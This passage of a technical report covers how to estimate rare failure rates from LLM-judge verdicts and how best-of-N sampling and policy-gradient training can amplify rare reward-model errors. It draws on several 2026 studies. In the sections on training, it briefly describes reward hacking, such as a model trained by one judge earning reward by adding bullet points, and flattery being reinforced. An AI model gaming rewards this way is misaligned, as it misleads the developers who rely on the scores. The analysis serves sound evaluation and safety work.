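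Those win rates were close to 50%, and the paper's simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, but its variance formulas also apply to rare failures. The table uses them for a true failure rate of 1%, with human labels on 1,000 randomly sampled outputs and unlimited judge verdicts. Judge C is the earlier judge that catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign outputs.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Model A | Model B | Judge C |
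|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| PPI | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

(These are large-sample approximations, and a sample with about 10 failures is small for this purpose.)

With Rogan–Gladen, using any of the three judges gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. With PPI++, adding judge B makes 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,140 labels alone, and adding judge C makes them as informative as about 1,700. C's low false positive rate again matters more than B's higher sensitivity.

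Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2. B's squared correlation is 0.59 when half the outputs are failures but 0.13 when 1% are. A developer who checked B on a balanced set would therefore wrongly conclude that it was good enough for rare failures.

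Analyzing a judge's uncorrected scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected scores found differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. That is a sensible general minimum, but at a 1% failure rate, 15 random outputs have an 86% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the basic PPI++ formula sets λ to zero and returns a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty, giving an upper limit of about 20%.

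To get more from few labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range calculated from the labeled cases. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. But with few labeled failures, the range rules out only fairly extreme values. If B catches 8 of 10 labeled failures, for example, the allowed range for its sensitivity is 60% to 88%.

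### Labels from a different mix of outputs

PPI needs labeled cases that represent the outputs being measured. If half of the labeled cases are failures, B flags 42% of all the labeled cases and therefore understates the failure rate in that sample by 8 points. PPI would add those 8 points to B's measured rate of 4.8% and report 12.8%, unless the developer first applied sampling weights. Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%, because it estimates B's error rates separately for failures and non-failures.

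Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, the share of correct answers was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate, but PPI didn't. This is consistent with the result from Chen and colleagues, because they assume that the labels come from a random sample of the same outputs. PPI++ is the better choice for a developer who can label such a sample, while one who has only an enriched set needs Rogan–Gladen or weights.

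### Testing against a safety limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a measured rate with the same formula. With judge B, a 2% limit becomes 5.5%. The system passes if its measured rate is below the converted limit by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both the measured rate and the judge's error rates.

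The second kind of uncertainty takes many human labels to reduce. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing the 2% limit, with a 5% risk of approving a system exactly at the limit. If the developer knew B's error rates exactly, it would need about 5,300 judge verdicts and no human labels. If it has to estimate them, it needs about 4,300 human labels even with unlimited judge verdicts. It would need only about 1,000 human labels if it ignored the judge and labeled random outputs.

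Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for what is lost by not knowing the judge's error rates. Their main illustration uses a failure-rate limit of 25%, where judges are much more useful than when failures are rare. They also found that PPI methods were better at approving safe systems, but they still prefer to estimate the judge's error rates because those rates help a developer choose a judge.

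### Reusing one calibration set for several models

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, a developer can estimate those rates once and use them for all later models. Comparing models is also easier, because the false positive rate cancels out when the developer subtracts one corrected rate from another.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer. On biology questions, Gemma was wrong 23.4% of the time and Qwen 28.2%, so Gemma was better by 4.8 points. (Fiedler reports accuracy, with "positive" meaning correct.)

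With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts made Gemma look 12.7 points worse than Qwen. Correcting both models with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge flagged about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so the correction treated Gemma's false alarms as failures. Some of these flags may have been reasonable, since a correct answer can follow from poor reasoning.

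Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly favored Gemma, but it estimated the difference at 14 or 15 points, with intervals that excluded the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled answers when the judge is poor, so the error may have come from an unrepresentative set of labeled answers.

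Sharing labels between models doesn't solve the problem for PPI++ either. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ must correctly estimate one model's failure rate using labels from another, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's J differs between models and treating a large difference as a warning. But a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J didn't clearly differ between them, but the shared correction made Gemma look significantly worse.

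When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most, but J can stay the same when it changes. Suppose B has a sensitivity of 81% and a false positive rate of 5% on a new model, instead of 80% and 4%. J is still 0.76. But if the new model's true failure rate is also 1%, correcting with the old error rates gives 2.3%. A developer should therefore compare the false positive rates directly, which is possible if the report includes both error rates for each model, as Fiedler also recommends.

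### A quality gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with the agent, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects in the study included mishandling a customer's confirmation and losing track of what was in the cart.

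The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the failure rate from this result. When the measured rate is zero, the numerator is minus the false positive rate, so the estimate is zero or negative for any judge that does better than guessing. If the gate never flags this kind of defect, its sensitivity and false positive rate are both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The measured rate would be 0% whether the agent failed in none of the conversations or all of them.

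Zero flags can be informative if the judge is known to catch failures. With a sensitivity of 80%, no flags in 100 conversations would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.8%, which is the rule-of-three limit of 3% divided by 0.8. The gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity may be zero, in which case zero flags would put no upper limit on the failure rate. PPI would still work with a random sample of human labels, but the estimate would come entirely from those labels.

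The gate missed the defects because it didn't use the judge's quality scores or any notes it wrote about suspected bugs. The judge, a language model, scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the request, matched the brand's voice and personalized its replies. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

The judge wrote notes about 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate flagged none. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the cart. The scoring had no category for such problems, so the judge marked down 113 of those conversations for brand voice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects defects but has no way to act on them.

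Connecting the notes to the gate might instead cause many false alarms. The judge wrote notes about 57% of conversations, but when two people independently reviewed a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. If that sample is typical, many of the notes don't correspond to real defects, although each reviewer missed some defects that the other caught.

The study covers one company's agent for one brand, and the test conversations deliberately included many situations that the gate handles badly. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. That figure counts distinct problems rather than faulty conversations, so the failure rate isn't necessarily 23%. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 6% to 55%. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but any developer can check for the same fault by running the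 gate on a few known failures.

### When to trust a corrected low rate

A corrected low rate is reliable only if the uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate is small compared with the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the developer wants this uncertainty to add a standard error of no more than 0.25 percentage points. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, that takes more than 10,000 benign labels for B but only about 640 for C. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same relative precision would take 100 times as many labels for each.

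The labels should come from ordinary use of the system being measured. If they come from another model or an enriched set, the developer needs evidence that the judge wrongly flags benign outputs as often there as it does in ordinary use of the measured system. A small random sample of the measured system's outputs can reveal a large difference between the two rates, but not a difference of half a percentage point.

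PPI++ is the better choice if the developer can label a random sample large enough to contain several failures. The developer can also check the corrected rate against the share of failures in that sample. A corrected rate far below that share suggests that something is wrong with the correction.

Whether a system meets a safety limit depends on the upper end of the interval. With 1,000 random labels, Model B as the judge and a PPI++ estimate of 1%, a developer could reasonably claim a failure rate below 2%, but not below 1%.

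## Do rare scoring errors matter once a model is trained or selected by the scores?

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favor outputs with high scores. A failure that gets a high score by mistake can therefore become more common in use than it was when the developer tested the reward model. The increase is easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling and can be large, but there are theoretical reasons to expect only a small increase from reinforcement learning, at least early in training.

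### Best-of-N and the highest scores

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is a failure that the reward model scores above every good output. A user who gets a single random output receives such a failure 0.1% of the time. With best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N outputs, the user receives one whenever any of the N outputs is such a failure.

Write q for the share of these failures. One output avoids them with probability 1 − q, and N independent outputs all avoid them with probability (1 − q)^N, so:

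P(the user gets one of these failures) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

This is 1.6% with 16 outputs, 6.2% with 64 and 50% with about 700. When N × q is small, the result is close to N × q, so 64 outputs make the failure about 62 times as common. The failure can never become more than N times as common.

Failures with low scores have the opposite fate, since best-of-N filters them out. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show which kind a reward model has. Suppose 1% of outputs are failures, and consider two hypothetical reward models. Model G scores a tenth of the failures above every benign output and the rest below every benign output. Model H scores every failure above the worst 10% of benign outputs and below the other 90%. Both models prefer the benign output in 90% of pairs, but they give very different results:

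| Outputs sampled | Failures chosen with Model G | Failures chosen with Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 1.6% | practically 0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | practically 0% |

With two samples, the result depends only on prevalence and pairwise accuracy, so G and H are equally good. With more than ten samples, picking an output at random would work better than using G.

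### What the ROC curve predicts

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived the general result for one prompt. Restated for failures, and ignoring ties, it is:

P(failure chosen) = N × prevalence × average over failures of (share of outputs that score lower)^(N − 1)

Each of the N outputs is a failure with probability equal to the prevalence, and a failure is selected only if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower. Dorner and colleagues write the average as an integral over the ROC curve. In their paper, "positive" means a correct answer, so their curve plots the share of correct answers scoring above each threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it.

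As N grows, only the top of the scale matters. If r is the number of times more likely a benign output is than a failure to get the very highest scores, the share of failures approaches:

prevalence / [prevalence + r × (1 − prevalence)]

At 1% prevalence, this is 0.05% if r is 20 and 1% if r is 1. For Model G, r is zero, so with enough samples the user always gets a failure. More samples never raise the failure rate if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never makes an output more likely to be a failure. Model G does not meet this condition at the top of its scale.

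Dorner and colleagues also prove that a scorer's results with few samples don't determine its results with many. If a scorer's share of failures levels off above zero as the number of samples N grows, a second scorer can match its results almost exactly up to any chosen N and then approach 0% failures, while a third can match them and then approach 100%. They saw a milder version of this on grade-school math problems, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as judges when few answers were sampled but diverged as N grew.

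Their experiments confirm the formula for fairly common errors. They estimated each curve from 1,000 responses to a question. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1-in-1,000 failures described above, so their method could easily miss a mistake like G's.

### Failures with widely spread scores

A reward model can have this problem without a separate group of top-scoring failures. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that a wider spread of scores among wrong answers than among correct ones is enough. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, then as more answers are sampled, the highest-scoring answer eventually comes from the set with the larger standard deviation, even if that set has a lower average.

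For example, suppose benign outputs have an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Failures make up 1% of outputs and have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model scores the benign output above the failure in 81% of pairs. Best-of-3 reduces the share of failures from 1% to about 0.35%, but the share rises to about 1.1% at N = 64 and nearly 5% at N = 1,000.

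Real scores often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

They propose stopping early, at roughly the point where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

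N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In the example above, N* is about 7. The formula leaves out how common failures are, and a fuller version in the paper that includes it gives about 17,000. Failures are fewest at N = 3, which matches neither value. Yano and colleagues say that N* only marks where the top scores cross.

Their stopping rule needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treats the one with the lower average as wrong answers. The rule improved accuracy on problems where extra samples did harm. It would be much less useful for rare failures. The rule requires at least 32 outputs, and if 1% of outputs are failures, there is a 72% chance that the first 32 contain none.

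A developer can limit the damage by using the scorer only to pass or reject outputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that picks at random among the outputs a verifier accepts. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one output passes, but doesn't change the share of passing outputs that are failures. With Model B from the running example, 20 of the 9,524 passed outputs are failures, so the user gets a failure 0.21% of the time however many outputs are sampled. But the developer gives up any improvement from choosing the best of the passed outputs.

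### Why training may hardly react

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model (the "policy") on scores, make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. An output's own effect on the update is proportional to its current probability, so a wrong reward has little direct effect if the model almost never writes that output.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of this. Take a correct reward function and a flawed one that differ only on a set of outputs Z. Train two copies of the same language model, one with each function. If Z is improbable enough at the start, the two copies stay close throughout training. In symbols:

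if π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)), then TV ≤ ε at every time up to T

Here π₀(Z) is the probability of Z under the starting model, and Δ is the largest reward error, which is at most 2 because rewards run from −1 to 1. Each output is represented by a list of numbers called a feature vector, and B is the largest norm of these vectors. T is the training time. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two trained models assign to the same set of outputs.

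The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. To get a sense of how long T is, suppose two unrelated outputs start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and −1. In the table, B is 1, Δ is 2 and ε is one percentage point.

| Training time T | Probability of the better output | Highest starting probability allowed for Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 72% | 1 in 2.2 million |
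| 3.3 | 90% | 1 in 26 quadrillion |
| 27 | 99% | about 1 in 10^119 |

A developer therefore can't conclude from the proposition that an error on 1 output in 1,000 is harmless in a training run long enough to be useful.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and training may tolerate much more than it allows. Suppose the misjudged output starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 1, and the only alternative is an unrelated output with a reward of −1. In the same mathematical setting, the misjudged output's probability rises from 0.10% to 0.11% after 27 units of time, doubles after about 125, and reaches 50% after about 250. If it started at 1 in a million, doubling and reaching 50% would each take about 1,000 times as long.

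Similarity between outputs can make the growth much faster. In Shang and colleagues' formula for the training updates, a common output with a high reward also raises the probability of outputs with similar features. For instance, if mild flattery earns high rewards, training on it could make extreme flattery more likely, even if the starting model almost never produces it. The correct reward function could cause the same rise at first, but unlike the flawed one, it would reduce extreme flattery once it became common.

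The rate of a rare failure can also change by a large factor when the total variation distance is small. For example, a distance of one percentage point allows a failure rate of 0.1% under the correct rewards and 1.1% under the flawed ones.

The proof covers a single prompt, linear softmax policies (in which the log-probability of an output depends linearly on its features) and exact gradients. Real training uses many prompts and estimates gradients from sampled outputs. A run that samples a million outputs would include about 1,000 examples of a 1-in-1,000 failure. If those examples share a feature, such as a certain phrase, the model can learn that feature across prompts. Shang and colleagues argue that their main insights carry over to practice, but they don't test how rare a misjudged safety failure must initially be to stay rare during training.

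The proposition also applies to correct rewards. Suppose one reward model penalizes a very rare failure and another does not, but they otherwise agree. Under the same conditions, training with either one produces nearly the same model, so the correct penalty has almost no effect. Best-of-N, by contrast, benefits from a correct low score immediately, because it rejects the failure whenever the sample contains an output with a higher score.

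### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify scoring errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward during training.

| Scoring error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: training can make the bad output common |
| A bad output gets a middling score and is more likely at the start than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on the bad output |
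| An output gets a wrong score that is still below the starting average | Usually benign: the output doesn't gain probability |
| An output that is improbable at the start gets a wrong score | Benign: the output has little influence |
| A mediocre output gets a low score and is more likely at the start than the best one | Beneficial: training reaches the best output sooner |

A rare failure that scores above everything else fits the first and fourth rows. It can do little harm in a short run but a lot of harm in a long one.

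One of their simulations shows how an error can help. The best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best. When training uses the correct rewards, the mediocre output gains probability first, and progress stalls once the model produces almost nothing else. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model learns to produce the best output without first stalling on the mediocre one.

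Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. But the relative saving their bounds guarantee grows slowly as that output gets rarer. Ignoring constants, it is the 13th root of one over the output's starting probability, or about a factor of three when that probability is one in a million.

The same effect appeared when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, whereas giving a point only when it followed both could teach it both. A developer who gives partial credit for answers that are helpful but not quite safe might have a similar problem, although these experiments didn't involve safety.

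### Accuracy that allows for harmless errors

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives some of them. A test item counts as correct if:

highest score among the worse responses < the larger of (score of the better response, average score of the language model's own responses)

Suppose the reward model's scores for the language model's responses to a prompt average 1, and it gives a refusal −3 and a harmful answer −2. This ranking is wrong, but training will generally make both responses less likely because they score below average, so harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake. It would count the mistake if the harmful answer scored 2, because training would then generally make that answer more likely.

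They compared this measure with ordinary accuracy by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. A separate reward model stood in for the true preferences. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the improvement after training than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to lower regret, the share of the best available improvement that the developer misses by choosing a reward model other than the best one.

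The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the ranking of the measures is uncertain.

Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to test items with improbable responses. This didn't consistently help, and they conclude that such responses are not a main reason for the weak correlations. But the experiment is weak evidence about rare errors, because the weights use the average probability per token, which removes most of the difference between common and rare outputs. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the language model is about 10^19 times as likely to write the first, but the first's weight is only 25% higher.

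### Does benchmark accuracy predict the outcome?

Ordinary accuracy seems to predict the results of best-of-N better than the results of training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but describe them only as a helpful signal for training with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Performance can also fall significantly if the reward model doesn't come from the same lineage as the language model it trains, so a developer can't simply choose the top reward model on the leaderboard.

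Even a strong correlation with best-of-N performance is little evidence about rare failures. Malik and colleagues used 16 candidates per prompt. At that size, if 1 in 1,000 candidates is a failure that gets the top score, 1.6% of the chosen answers would be failures, too few to change an average score much.

Earlier work also found a weak link between accuracy and training results. Shang and colleagues cite three such studies, including *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, ICLR 2025).

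One explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also requires the scores of likely outputs to differ enough. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the language model's own outputs. When the variance is low, the updates are tiny. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / variance^(1/3).

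Training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one still gives high scores to some good outputs that the language model is likely to generate. The same reward model's scores can also vary widely across one language model's outputs and only slightly across another's, so no single accuracy score can show how well it will work for training every model.

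When failures are rare, even a perfect scorer's scores can have very low variance. If a scorer gives 1 to every benign output and 0 to every failure, the variance is 0.25 when half the outputs are failures, about 0.01 when 1% are, and about 0.0001 when 1 in 10,000 are. In the last case, the scores provide almost no training signal.

### Similar judges, opposite results

Low variance mostly slows training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where training made the language model worse. They compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing the better response, and used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B.

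| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Reward during training | Rose | Rose |
| Performance of the trained model | Improved | Collapsed |

The two judges were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B more often gave unsound reasons for correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues illustrate this error with two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. This doesn't lower the judge's test score. During training, however, a language model can earn higher rewards by adding bullet points, whether or not its replies become kinder. A misleading cue that rarely changes the verdict on existing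 responses can then affect most new responses.

This explanation is plausible, but comparing two judges can't establish it, because they differ in more than their reasons. Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the language model it trained, and Malik and colleagues found that this matters. The same model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators.

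More direct evidence comes from training new judges. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.9% to 88.1%, but its share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. Also requiring sound reasons raised accuracy to 92.0% and lowered that share to 14.6%. Language models trained with judges of this kind reportedly improved consistently. These results support checking a judge's reasons, but they don't show how many of the earlier errors were rare.

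### How often optimization reaches the error

The result for best-of-N and the proposition about training are consistent. Both start with a rare misjudged output, but they describe different amounts of pressure toward high scores. Choosing the best of 64 samples immediately makes the failure up to 64 times as common. A short training run may barely change how often it occurs, while a longer one, or one that rewards similar outputs, may make it common.

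How far training could eventually go depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the DPO formula given earlier, β sets the strength of this penalty. Rearranging the formula shows that, under the best possible policy, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score / β). Suppose a failure with a starting probability of 0.1% scores one point above everything else:

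| β | Probability of the failure under the best possible policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

"Best possible" here means best according to the flawed scores. Real training may stop long before reaching that policy, which is why Shang and colleagues can find little effect where this calculation gives a large one. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. As the penalty approaches zero, the best possible policy produces only outputs above the threshold, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Training therefore approaches the failure rate among those outputs.

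A random sample from the starting model must be very large to show how common misjudged failures will be under either method. Suppose a developer plans to use best-of-64 and wants to show that top-scoring failures will make up less than 0.1% of the chosen outputs. Their share of the starting model's outputs must then be below about 1 in 64,000. By the rule of three, showing this with a random sample would take about 192,000 labeled outputs with no such failures.

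Testing the selected outputs directly takes far fewer labels. The developer can run best-of-64 on 3,000 representative prompts, generating 192,000 outputs, and label only the 3,000 winners. If none is a failure, the upper limit on their failure rate is 0.1%, and it covers every kind of failure that best-of-64 might select. The developer has to repeat the test if N increases. A search for misjudged outputs can supplement this test by finding errors that random prompts miss, but it can't estimate the failure rate.

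The equivalent check for training is to label random outputs from several stages of the run, including the final model. The reward can't replace these labels, since it rose steadily under both of the judges that Lai and colleagues compared. If the developer then uses best-of-N on the trained model, the effects of training and selection multiply. For example, if training raises the rate of a top-scoring failure from 1 in 1,000 outputs to 1 in 200, that failure would make up 27% of the outputs chosen by best-of-64.
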